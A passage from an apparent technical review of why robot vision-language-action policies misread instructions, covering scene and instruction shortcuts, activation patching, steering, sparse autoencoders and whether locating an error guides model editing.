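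Their own remedy, LangForce, changes the training by adding 64 learned tokens that collect information for the action module. In one training pass these tokens come before the instruction and can draw only on the image, and in another they come after it and can draw on both. An extra loss term then favours action information that helps predict the instruction better than the image alone does. This raised average success on SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%. The model still showed no clear gain from the verbal corrections that Park and colleagues tried.

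One can also think of the scene as supplying a goal of its own. Dorn, Alex and Krueger, in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, studied agents in a simple environment where an explicit input could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, often for no apparent reason. The explanation they explore is that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues, much as an explicit instruction would. For a robot policy, this idea amounts to writing

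*a* = *f*(*s*, *e*(*g*), *k*(*s*))

where *k*(*s*) is the goal that the scene suggests. Mathematically this adds nothing, since *f* already had *s* as an input. But it separates two uses of the camera image, finding the objects and guessing the task. In training, *e*(*g*) and *k*(*s*) always agree, so the loss doesn't determine which of them the policy will follow when they conflict. The target-replacement experiment creates exactly that conflict, and in most trials the policies followed *k*(*s*).

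This describes the behaviour, and Dorn and colleagues found the choice of goal hard to explain even in a small environment. The description also assumes that whatever competes with the instruction comes from the scene, but sometimes it comes from the instruction itself.

### A shortcut inside the instruction

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined six VLAs: OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA, TurboVLA, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5. They recorded where the gripper first closed, and counted a "reach" when it closed on the requested object.

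The first test swapped the requested object with another in the scene and left the instruction unchanged. The models other than π0.5 closed the gripper at the object's old position in 796 of 800 episodes. π0.5 did so in 121 of 200 and reached the moved object in 42. This result has two possible explanations, because either the scene's usual task or the object's name could have led the models to the old position.

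The researchers therefore left the scene alone and asked for a different object. They chose five cases in which three positions differed: the position of the scene's usual target, the requested object's position in its own training scenes, and its current position. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA went to the scene's usual target in every episode, and SmolVLA did so in 167 of 200. Zhang and colleagues call this a scene shortcut. π0 went to the requested object's old training position in 197 of 200 episodes, π0-FAST in 191 and π0.5 in 157. This is an instruction shortcut, in which an arm asked for butter goes to where the butter used to be and grips whatever is there now. π0.5 gripped the requested object only twice.

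These results don't fit easily with those of Jiang and colleagues. Both teams found that π0.5 rarely goes to a newly requested object, and Zhang and colleagues measured the same rate, 13.0%, in a larger test over all ten LIBERO-Object scenes. But Jiang and colleagues saw nearly all the remaining trials go to the scene's usual target, while Zhang and colleagues, in their five chosen cases, saw most of them go to the requested object's old position. Part of the difference may come from the layout. LIBERO-Object has only two training positions, so the usual target can stand exactly where the requested object stood in training, and the same movement then fits both descriptions. This can't explain all of the difference, because at most 0.5% of π0.5's trials in Jiang and colleagues' study went to any third object. The teams may also have used differently fine-tuned copies of the model. Which shortcut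 dominates in π0.5 will remain uncertain until someone runs both tests on the same copy.

To test whether the models could still find the object they were failing to reach, Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly the tokens for an object's name attended to each patch of the camera image. In PaliGemma, the vision-language model from which all three π models start, this attention follows an object to its new position. It does so in π0.5 too, where attention to the moved object was 6.4 times as strong as attention to the image as a whole, averaged over nine objects. In π0 it was 0.8 times as strong. The two models already differed after their general robot training, before fine-tuning on LIBERO. So π0 seems to have lost much of the ability to connect a name with an object in view, while π0.5 kept it and usually went to the old position anyway.

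### Blocking the two routes

Attention patterns don't show what causes an action, so Zhang and colleagues intervened on the two pathways by which the instruction can reach the action expert in π0.5. On the grounding pathway, the vectors for image patches take in information from the words, and the action expert then reads those image vectors. On the direct pathway, the action expert reads the vectors for the words themselves. The researchers blocked one pathway at a time by setting the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer, while keeping the image and instruction the same.

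They ran 200 episodes under each condition with the requested object in its new position. They excluded two of the five tasks from the count of reaches because the moved object happened to stand where another object had stood in training. The count of completed tasks covers all five, so it can exceed the count of reaches.

| Route blocked in π0.5 | Reaches to moved object | First closes at its old position | Tasks completed |
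|---|---|---|---|
| none | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| grounding pathway | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| direct pathway | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Blocking the grounding pathway eliminated the reaches, so the network had been using its ability to find the object. Blocking the direct pathway more than doubled them, so information on that route had been steering the arm away from the object. With both pathways blocked, there were only 4 reaches, so the additional ones depended on the grounding pathway. Repeating the experiment with 250 episodes per condition gave the same pattern, with 35 reaches with both pathways intact, none without the grounding pathway and 71 without the direct one.

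The mask neither damaged nor improved the policy in general. With the direct pathway blocked, π0.5 still reached objects in their usual places in 199 of 200 episodes. In those scenes, locating the butter and going to its usual position require the same movement, so ordinary tests cannot show which one the policy relies on. Blocking the direct pathway in π0 produced no reaches to moved objects, as expected if the model can no longer locate them.

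Another experiment indicates that the direct pathway carries information about where the named object was during training. In the orange juice task, the researchers gave only the action expert an instruction, which was for a different object. All 50 first gripper closes were at that object's training position, compared with 30 when there was no instruction.

Preventing the action expert from reading only the object's name left π0.5 at 30 reaches, about the same as the original 29. π0.5 improved only when the expert could read none of the instruction. The backbone lets each word's vector take in information from the others, so the association with the old position had probably spread beyond the name. Changing the vector for "butter" alone might not remove it.

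The two routes also overlap. The word vectors already contain information from the image when the action expert reads them, and some of the shortcut may travel through the image vectors too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both points. All their experiments used one simulated arm in LIBERO scenes.

### Strengthening one route and weakening the other

Blocking the direct pathway still left most moved objects unreached, so Zhang and colleagues built a method that also strengthens the grounding pathway. They call it Pathway-Separated Guidance. At each step of refining noise into movements, π0.5's action expert predicts a velocity *v*, the direction and size of the next change. The method computes this velocity three times: normally, with the main camera's image vectors unable to read the names of objects, and with the action expert unable to read the instruction. Subtracting the second result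 from the first gives *G*, the effect of grounding. Subtracting the third from the first gives *D*, the effect of the direct pathway. The robot then uses

*v*′ = *v* + 5*G* − *D*

for the motion of the arm and the unchanged *v* for opening and closing the gripper. No weights change, and nobody has to tell the system where the object is. Each query to the model takes about 0.25 seconds instead of about 0.16.

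On all ten LIBERO-Object tasks with moved objects, the share of episodes with a reach rose from 22.0% to 52.6%, and task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. In three groups of tasks where the researchers changed the request and kept the scene, average success rose only from 29.6% to 34.3%. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The researchers chose the factor of 5 using tasks and starting positions that overlapped with the test. In episodes where neither the task nor the starting position had been used to choose it, the share with a reach still rose from 18.2% to 42.5%.

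An older method shows why the two effects need separate treatment. Counterfactual action guidance amplifies the difference between the velocity with the instruction and the velocity without it, which strengthens the memory of the old position along with the search for the object. For the alphabet soup, reaches fell from 21 to 5 of 50, and most of the first gripper closures were on the butter, which now stood where the soup had been. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 87.7%. Making a policy more sensitive to its instructions can therefore make this kind of error worse.

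Pathway-Separated Guidance can only strengthen grounding that the network already has. On π0 it produced 6 reaches in 500 episodes. On π0.5 it added no reaches for the barbecue sauce in its exchanged position, where attention from the name didn't single out the right bottle. Jiang and colleagues also use a request for barbecue sauce to illustrate misplaced attention in π0.5. In their example, attention from the name stayed on the tomato sauce. This may therefore show one of the objects that π0.5 has trouble finding rather than how it treats requests in general.

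Distance also limits the method. In a set of LIBERO-Goal scenes with targets more than 30 centimetres from their training positions, it raised reaches from 24% to 50%. When the researchers replaced *G* with a push towards the object's true position, reaches rose to 81%, but only 18% of episodes succeeded. So a correct target doesn't guarantee that the rest of the policy can finish the task from an unfamiliar position.

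### What each diagnosis means for the repair

If the encoder maps two different requests to the same vector, the repair has to change the encoder. None of the experiments above found this in a VLA, and the probes are evidence against it for the objects they covered. It may still be common for relative descriptions such as "the middle bowl", which the probes did not test.

If a policy relies on a scene shortcut, encoding the request more accurately will do little, because the action hardly depends on the request. The repair has to change how the request and the scene are combined, either in the action module or in the backbone layers that merge words with images. The training examples need several different requests for each scene. With only one request per scene, the inequality from information theory applies again, and retraining will push the network to use the request no more than the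 original training did.

An instruction shortcut is harder to classify. The robot behaves as if "pick up the butter" meant "pick up whatever is where the butter was", which is behaviourally a goal-interpretation error. But inside π0.5, the grounding pathway also interprets the same words correctly. Both routes use the same word vectors, so removing the old position from those vectors could also weaken the search for the object. The action expert has its own weights for reading the backbone's vectors, and changing those might weaken the direct route while leaving the backbone intact. Zhang and colleagues changed no weights, so this remains untested.

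In π0, the connection between a name and an object in view is itself weak. Neither blocking nor amplifying a route restored it, so a repair would have to rebuild it in the backbone, where the model combines the words with the image. This case comes closest to a faulty goal encoder, even though a probe might still recover the right word.

The diagnosis can differ between requests to the same model. π0.5 can find the alphabet soup but usually goes to the wrong place, while for the barbecue sauce it seems to lack a reliable link between the name and the bottle. Success on a reworded request would show that the policy can do the task, but not which pathway caused the original failure. Identifying the pathway requires intervening on that particular failure, such as with a mask or activation patching.

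## How far can a goal be located inside a trained network?

Activation patching tests whether a particular internal activation accounts for the difference between two runs of a network. To study a misread goal, an engineer keeps the scene the same in both runs and changes only the instruction. The robot that fetches the vessel on "cup" and the bowl on "mug" would be a suitable case:

1. Run the network on "cup", which succeeds, and store its activations. This is the clean run.
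2. Run it on "mug", which fails, and measure how far the movement is from the right one. This is the corrupted run.
3. Run it on "mug" again, but at one layer and position replace the activation with the stored one from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.
4. Measure the movement again and compare it with step 2.

Let *M* be the measure, *z* the activation at layer ℓ in the corrupted run, and *z*⁺ the activation at the same place in the clean run. The effect of the patch is

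AcP(ℓ) = *M*(*z* ← *z*⁺) − *M*(*z*)

If *M* measures error, a large negative value means the patch brought the movement closer to the correct one, so the copied activation carries information that affects the behaviour.

Correcting the robot's behavior by patching a layer doesn't show that the error arose there. Suppose the engineer copies the entire internal state of a simple layered network at layer 10 from the clean run into the failed one. Every later layer then computes what it computed in the clean run, so the robot fetches the vessel wherever the error came from. A patch helps to locate something only if it copies just a small part of the state.

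The masking experiments on π0.5 blocked a pathway, which tests whether the network needs a piece of information. Patching can instead test whether restoring that information is enough, a distinction *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) points out.

The method is slow because every layer and position needs its own run. π0.5's action expert has 18 layers and works on 50 actions at a time, so testing each combination on one example would take 900 runs. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from the clean run, the corrupted run and one backward pass. The backward pass computes the gradient ∇*M*, which is how fast *M* would change if each activation changed very slightly. Multiplying that slope by the actual difference between the activations gives

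AP(ℓ) ≈ (*z*⁺ − *z*)ᵀ ∇*M*(*z*)

The estimate is good when *M* is roughly linear between *z* and *z*⁺. Suppose instead that the error is 1 while an activation is below 1, and 0 once it is above. The activation is 0 in the corrupted run and 2 in the clean run. Patching it would remove the whole error, but the slope at 0 is zero, so the estimate is (2 − 0) × 0 = 0, and attribution patching would miss this activation. The method is safest for choosing candidates for real patches.

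### The maze-solving network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for a goal inside an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The agent sees an image of a maze and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. The network has 3.5 million parameters and no input that specifies a goal, so any goal it pursues must come from its weights and the image.

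When the cheese was outside the top-right corner, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes that contained a fork where the routes to the two places divide. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model based on three distances correctly predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese in 82.4% of mazes. One of the distances was the straight line from the fork to the cheese, which still helped predict the result after the researchers accounted for the number of steps the agent would have to walk. Cheese that was close in a straight line apparently attracted the agent even when walls made the route long.

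Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it follows. The statistics alone would also fit a single fixed rule that weighs the cheese against the corner. The better evidence comes from changing the network's activations.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that corresponds to positions in the maze. When the researchers moved the cheese around one maze, high values in 11 of the channels moved with it. They then overwrote these 11 channels with values from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affect behaviour mainly by encoding where the cheese is, although they carry some other information too.

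The researchers could also steer the agent by editing activations by hand. When they set one of the 32,768 activations at that layer to +5.5, in a single channel, the agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. They measured success by the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to a target. Averaged over all the squares of 13 × 13 mazes, this mean was 0.647 when they changed one activation and 0.695 when they changed one in each of the 11 channels. Moving the real cheese to the target worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese that the search had missed.

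These channels hold the position of the cheese, which is different from holding the goal of reaching it. When the researchers copied in values from a maze where the cheese was far from the corner, the agent ignored the location those values indicated, much as it often ignored real cheese that far from the corner. Whatever determines whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner was still working, and it wasn't contained in the channels they had changed. In a robot policy, the equivalent finding would be a set of vectors that record where the mug is. The robot needs that information both to fetch the mug and to avoid knocking it over while fetching something else.

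Mini and colleagues came closer to the goals themselves by subtracting the network's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese, which gave them a "cheese vector". They also built a vector for the top-right corner. Each vector worked in only one direction. Subtracting the cheese vector while the agent was choosing its moves made it much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding the corner vector attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector at the same time produced both effects, which suggests that the two tendencies depend on partly separate mechanisms. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network.

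### An agent with reflexes and no goal to replace

In a preliminary experiment on another small agent, researchers had less success with activations and more with weights. The agent, a transformer with about 5 million parameters, had learned to play Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft. The game's tasks build on one another, so the researchers hoped to find a representation of the current goal that they could replace.

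Linear probes trained on a game-playing agent's activations accurately predicted its likely goals and subgoals. Probes given only the raw state of the game were just as accurate, because an agent's surroundings and inventory usually make the sensible next step obvious. The activations therefore contained no detectable information about goals beyond what was already in the agent's input. Shifting the activations along the directions the probes had learned didn't make the agent pursue a different goal.

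Next, the experimenters fine-tuned copies of the agent, rewarding each for only one activity, such as killing cows. They transplanted a small share of the changed weights into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the network, were enough for the original to match the fine-tuned copy at the new activity.

Different activities involved different weights. The experimenters found no shared component that they could direct towards an arbitrary goal, and no sign of long-range planning towards one. They describe the agent as having reflexes tied to particular goals, such as a tendency to mine coal when coal is nearby, which fine-tuning can strengthen. This interpretation is plausible but hard to confirm, because the transplanted weights came from new training, and some of them may have added a behaviour instead of showing where the agent already stored it.

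### Where changes of wording affect the movement

Neither of these agents took instructions. Wulff and Cangelosi applied patching to two policies that do, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, both fine-tuned on LIBERO-10, a set of long household tasks in simulation. They sampled 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and corrupted the instruction in five ways:

- replacing a noun or verb with a synonym
- replacing it with a broader term, such as "fruit" for "apple"
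- reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right"
- replacing an object's name with something that appears in no LIBERO scene
- deleting the whole instruction

For each layer of the action expert, they estimated how much the attention output contributed to the change in the predicted movement. The measure *M* was the model's training loss, which is the squared difference between the velocity the model predicted and the velocity that would lead to the demonstrated movement.

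In GR00T N1.7, the effects were concentrated in roughly the first ten of the 32 layers and faded past the middle. They rose and fell in a regular pattern matching the placement of the cross-attention layers, where the action module reads the backbone's vectors. Reversed directions had their largest effects at layers 3, 5 and 7. In π0.5, the effects were more scattered, clustering in the earliest layers, around layer 6 and after layer 12. The difference may come from how the two models connect the backbone to the action module, but Wulff and Cangelosi treat this as a hypothesis because the models differ in many other ways.

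Reversing a direction generally had a much larger estimated effect than changing an object's name. In GR00T N1.7, naming an object that wasn't in the scene had almost the same effect as using a synonym for the correct object. Changing verbs affected π0.5 more than changing nouns did, while the opposite was true for GR00T N1.7.

The researchers also compared the clean and corrupted activations using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether the same pairs of inputs are similar in both sets of activations. In GR00T N1.7, reversed directions hardly changed CKA, although they had some of the largest effects on the robot's movement. An engineer who looked for the layer where two instructions' activations differed most could therefore miss the difference that changed the robot's behaviour.

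Most of this layer-by-layer picture comes from attribution patching, which estimates effects from gradients, so Wulff and Cangelosi checked a selection of layers by patching them directly. The correlation between the two methods was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 for π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At several layers, direct patching found a strong effect of reversed directions, while attribution patching estimated almost none. Leaving out the reversed directions barely changed the correlation. Direct patching did support the importance of π0.5's early layers, but the finer details of its map are unreliable.

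Even a reliable map would show only where the wording matters. The loss compares every prediction with the original demonstration, so if someone changes "left" to "right" and the robot correctly moves right, the loss goes up, just as it would if the new word had confused the robot. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) gives an example of the difference between influence and understanding. Deleting the instruction reduced π0.5's success on LIBERO-Goal from 92.6% to 5.8%, so the policy clearly depended on the words. But in another test, with only 30 episodes, the policy did a task 96.7% of the time when told not to do it.

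### The route from the words to the movement

Patching the action expert can't show how the goal got there from the backbone. Shi and colleagues investigated this by blocking attention at two stages. In the first, where a VLA processes the image and the instruction, they stopped the two from exchanging information. In the second, where it produces the movement, they stopped it from reading the text or the image. They tested π0.5 and the original OpenVLA, in which a single language model reads the instruction and produces the actions. Each figure in the table is a success rate over 200 episodes.

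| Model | What they blocked | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | nothing | 96.0% | 99.5% | 93.5% |
| π0.5 | exchange between words and image | 11.5% | 71.5% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | action expert reading the text | 96.5% | 98.0% | 39.0% |
| π0.5 | both of these | 10.5% | 46.0% | 71.5% |
| π0.5 | action expert reading the image | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | nothing | 74.5% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
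| OpenVLA | exchange between words and image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | actions reading the text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | actions reading the image | 16.0% | 32.5% | 1.0% |

LIBERO-Goal is the most useful column because its tasks require the robot to use the instruction. π0.5 did just as well there when its action expert had no access to the instruction's words, so the grounding pathway, which runs through the image vectors, was enough on its own. With only the direct pathway left, success fell to 11.5%. So in familiar scenes, the part of π0.5's goal that the robot acts on is mostly in the image vectors. An engineer who examined only the vectors at the instruction's words would miss most of it, at least in the later layers.

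The LIBERO-10 column shows why such experiments need care. Blocking the exchange between words and image reduced success to zero, but blocking the expert's access to the text as well raised it to 71.5%. Blocking a second route cannot give the expert more information, so the zero must reflect damage as well as missing information, perhaps because word vectors formed without the image led the expert to the wrong actions. With both routes blocked, no information about the instruction could reach the expert, so the 71.5% also shows how often the scene reveals the task.

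OpenVLA needed to read the prompt while it produced each action. Blocking only this access made the model fail in every group of tasks, and blocking it at just some of the layers reduced success on LIBERO-10 to zero. The model depended on this access in several parts of the network. The prompt includes a fixed question around the instruction, so some of the failures may have causes other than losing the goal. Still, OpenVLA has no obvious point where it has finished reading the request and only has to act on it.

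### Supplying a goal without the instruction

If part of the network holds the goal, an engineer should be able to put a goal there and see the robot pursue it. Grant and colleagues tried this in two parts of the network, with very different implications.

In the first experiment, Grant and colleagues recorded the activations of π0.5's action expert during one task and copied them into the same layers during another. The robot moved more like the recorded task than the current one in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. In a test with a real arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres after making the recording, and the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials. They conclude that the action expert holds a motor program tied to coordinates.

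However, they overwrote the last two of 18 layers and replaced the activations at all 50 action positions. The network had almost nothing left to compute except the conversion of those activations into movements, so the result is close to what replaying the recorded movements would produce. It locates the movement just before the output, where it has to be, and shows little about how the network represents the goal.

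The second experiment is much more informative. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with a filler string of the same length, made of words such as "the" and "of", so the policy had no stated goal. They then edited a single layer of the vision-language model to see whether the robot would complete a chosen task in a scene that allowed several. They tried three kinds of edit:

- a copy of the activations that the true instruction produces, averaged over several runs
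- the average difference between the true instruction and the filler, calculated and added separately at each position
- one direction, averaged over the positions and added equally to all of them

The table shows how often each policy completed the chosen task. A dash means that the researchers reported no result.

| Edit | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
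| none, true instruction | 139/150 | 46/50 | 86/90 | 91/100 | 30/30 |
| none, filler | 12/150 | 0/50 | 2/90 | 3/100 | 6/30 |
| copied activations | 137/150 | 44/50 | – | – | – |
| separate difference at each position | – | 26/50 | 50/90 | 93/100 | 8/30 |
| one shared direction | 113/150 | 0/150 | – | – | – |
| random edit of the same size | 6/150 | 0/150 | 3/90 | 10/100 | 6/30 |
| edit from another task | 2/150 | 1/150 | 0/90 | 0/100 | 0/30 |

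Editing one layer restored much or nearly all of the lost success in four of the five policies. The controls rule out the possibility that any large disturbance would have made the robot do something useful. In π0.5, adding the shared direction at layer 2 worked on nine of ten tasks. An earlier pilot at layers 9 and 13 had found nothing, which fits the results from blocked attention. The backbone seems to process the words in early layers and pass the result to the image vectors, after which changing the word vectors has little effect.

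Copying the activations works, but this is weaker evidence of where the goal is located than it seems. At an early layer, the vectors for the instruction's words still closely reflect the words themselves, so copying all of them is almost the same as giving the robot the instruction. The shared direction is stronger evidence, because it contains nothing about the order of the words or their positions. But it isn't a general-purpose location for goals. Each task needs its own direction, computed from runs of that task in the same scene, so the method restores a goal that the policy could already pursue.

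OpenVLA-OFT is the exception. It processes image and instruction together in a single stack, and editing the whole sequence at one layer produced 8 successes in 30, compared with 6 for the filler alone. The test is rough, with only three episodes per task, but the result fits the expectation that a goal is harder to isolate when the same layers process the instruction and prepare the action.

### Features that a second network finds

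A goal might also be compact in a way that isn't visible in individual layers or positions. Researchers look for such structure with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct activations by combining a few features from a large collection. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, and changing it changes the behaviour accordingly.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) applied this method to robot policies. They found features for movements, features for meanings, and features that had memorised particular training episodes. Changing the features affected what the robots did. Fine-tuning on small datasets increased the share of memorisation, while larger datasets and knowledge insulation, the training method of Driess and colleagues, encouraged more general features. In the part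 of this work on π0.5, according to Grant and colleagues, features could steer which object a real robot chose when the prompt was empty.

Other directions concern how the robot moves. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* identified directions in π0 and OpenVLA for how fast and which way the robot moves, and used them to alter behaviour without retraining. A speed control would be of little use to an engineer who wanted a robot to fetch a mug instead of a bowl, so steering a VLA successfully doesn't always show that its goal has been located.

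*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns against expecting the features to be clean, because a policy has no need to form abstractions that carry over from one task to another. Results from Grant and colleagues support this. They switched off single features linked to concepts such as "open" or "bowl" and measured success on individual tasks. This had no effect in 54% of the tests on π0.5 and 92% of those on OpenVLA-OFT. They take this as a sign that the networks spread each concept redundantly over several features. Some of the features may also have been irrelevant to the task, even though their activity coincided with the concept.

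### How often a goal has one compact location

On this evidence, a goal can seldom be traced to one compact location, meaning a single direction or small set of activations that determines it. π0.5 comes closest to having one. In SmolVLA, a shared direction failed at every strength that Grant and colleagues tried. Edits to X-VLA and GR00T N1.5 apparently need different values at different positions too. When the researchers averaged the successful edits over positions, completed tasks fell from 50 to 14 of 90 in X-VLA and from 93 to 24 of 100 in GR00T N1.5. X-VLA's encoder also spreads the instruction into the image vectors, so the edit had to cover those.

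More policies, four out of five, meet a looser standard that editing one layer is enough to supply a goal. But that layer may not be the only place where an edit would work. In π0.5 the edit succeeded at both layer 2 and layer 5, as one would expect if the information passes through both. The maze-solving network had ways of tracking the cheese beyond the 11 channels. In such cases, an engineer has found a place from which to influence the goal, but the network may also represent that goal elsewhere.

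The count also comes from favourable conditions. Four of the five policies were tested on ten or fewer tasks from LIBERO-Goal, and SmolVLA on five from LIBERO-Object. All the tests were in simulation and used goals the policy had already learned. Most importantly, the filler supplied no goal that could interfere with the edit. A robot that misreads "mug" already has a wrong goal, and its word and image vectors keep supplying that goal while the engineer tries to insert the right one.

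## Does locating an error show where to repair it?

Suppose an engineer patches the robot that misreads "mug", and the results point to layer 10 of the backbone. It seems natural to repair layer 10, but that decision rests on four claims:

1. Copying the layer's activations from a successful run corrects the movement, so those activations carry the error.
2. The layer's own weights produce the error and don't just pass on one from an earlier layer.
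3. Some change to those weights would correct the robot's behaviour.
4. That change would work better, or do less damage, than a change elsewhere.

Patching gives direct evidence only for the first claim. It changes activations during one run, whereas a repair changes weights used in every run. Researchers have tested the step from location to repair mainly by changing facts stored in language models.

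### Tracing a fact and editing it

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching in which the corrupted run comes from random noise. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used it on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They took a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and added noise to the vectors for its subject, so that the model lost the answer. They then restored the original activations at one token in five neighbouring MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token's vector separately. The middle layer's score is the share of the lost probability that returns:

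tracing effect = (*p*restored − *p*noised) / (*p*clean − *p*noised)

Here *p* is the probability of the correct answer. For "Seattle" it was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 with noise, so a restoration that raised it to 0.462 would have an effect of 0.5. For each layer, the researchers kept the highest score over all tokens.

Next they edited the same facts, one layer at a time, with ROME, a method that computes a small change to one MLP weight matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They measured success as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

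rewrite score = (*p*after − *p*before) / (1 − *p*before)

where *p* is now the probability of the false answer. If one should edit a fact where the model stores it, a high tracing effect at a layer should go with a high rewrite score there. Across 652 facts, it did not. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

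These two percentages make the case look stronger than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from failures at the last layer, which left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these combinations of method and task, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance. That left much more unexplained, yet tracing still added at most 3.2%.

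Tracing helped most in a task designed to resemble it, in which the researchers fine-tuned the model to answer correctly despite the noise. Tracing explained an additional 3% of the variance in that task, but an engineer would still have done better to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

Tracing can still suggest a region to search, even if tracing a single fact is little help in deciding where to edit that fact. Averaged over many facts, tracing pointed to the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject, where editing works well. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same region in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced ones but did not match them exactly, so they chose the layers by trying edits.

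Tracing a single request may also give an unstable answer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that three sentences about the Eiffel Tower, all with "Paris" as the answer, led to layers 16, 12 and 20. Results are slightly more favourable for a model that also takes images, which makes it closer to a VLA's backbone. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), edits to traced layers scored 95.2 for reliability, against 94.8 for edits to the last three layers. Edits to traced layers also scored higher on a fine-grained test of generalisation (75.0 against 70.9), but lower on one of locality (17.4 against 19.8).

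### Why the best place to edit may be elsewhere

The smallest repair can be in a layer that didn't cause the error. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total that later layers read. Suppose three layers contribute to a robot's choice, and the robot takes the mug if the total is positive. On the failing instruction they contribute +1, −4 and +1, for a total of −2. Tracing would correctly identify the middle layer as the cause, but adding 3 to any of the contributions makes the total +1 and corrects the choice. If later layers also triple any change to the first layer's output, adding 1 to that output is enough, so the smallest repair is in the first layer.

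Hase and colleagues hypothesize that something similar happens with facts, and that an edit at one layer can override information the model gathers at earlier or later layers. One difficulty is that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so it ought to matter where new information enters.

Conversely, an edit can fail even when tracing finds the right place. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examines language models that get plus and minus signs wrong in mathematics. Several layers write the sign along a shared direction, and when an intervention misses some of these layers, they compensate. In the example above, this would be like correcting the middle layer, after which the third changes its contribution from +1 to −3.

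### Experiments with a known location

Tracing might fail to guide edits only because it locates facts badly. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, ruled this out by choosing in advance where two language models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, would store some facts. They randomly selected 10% of the vectors that the MLP layers combine into their output, and trained only those vectors on facts about fictitious authors. They then tried to make the models forget the facts by changing either the same vectors or a random set of equal size elsewhere.

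Knowing the right location gave no detectable advantage. Across four methods of forgetting and five random seeds, both sets of vectors gave about the same balance between losing the chosen facts and keeping everything else, and every *p*-value was above 0.3. However, both sets were scattered over the whole model, so the experiment compares some vectors with others of the same kind and does not show whether it matters which layer or module an engineer edits.

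A newer experiment, *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026), found that knowing where information is stored can help keep it from resurfacing after further training. The researchers trained invented people's personal details into chosen weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. In the smaller model, the best ordinary forgetting method suppressed email addresses almost as well as a method given the storage locations, even though it hardly targeted those weights. Its changes distinguished them from other weights with a score of 0.515, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.915 for the method given the locations. When the researchers then trained the models on other people's details, the method given the locations let the fewest forgotten email addresses resurface. For numerical details such as phone numbers, the two methods prevented resurfacing equally well.

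The informed method used a different training objective from the other methods, so Boglioni and colleagues changed both where and how the model was made to forget. Lee and colleagues kept the method fixed but did not test whether the facts would return. For a robot, the corresponding risk is that later fine-tuning on a new task could revive the misreading.

### What a successful edit shows about location

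Engineers sometimes reason in the other direction and take a successful repair as proof that they found the source of the error. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this inference in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using a language model with 1,024 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. An earlier method had used probes to choose 16 heads that seemed to represent truthfulness, then shifted their outputs to make the model's answers more truthful. Shifting 16 random heads in the same way had much less effect, which looks like good evidence that the chosen heads were special.

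Wang and Veitch then replaced the shift with the best edit they could find at each location, training small weight changes that could alter the output of only the selected heads. Edits at the 16 chosen heads now worked about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, but so did edits at random heads. They also tried editing 24 heads one at a time. Five of these edits worked as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, and none of those five heads had scored well on the probes.

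A successful edit therefore shows that a location can influence the behaviour, which is enough for a repair. Showing that the behaviour resides there would require evidence that edits elsewhere fail, even when they are well suited to their locations.

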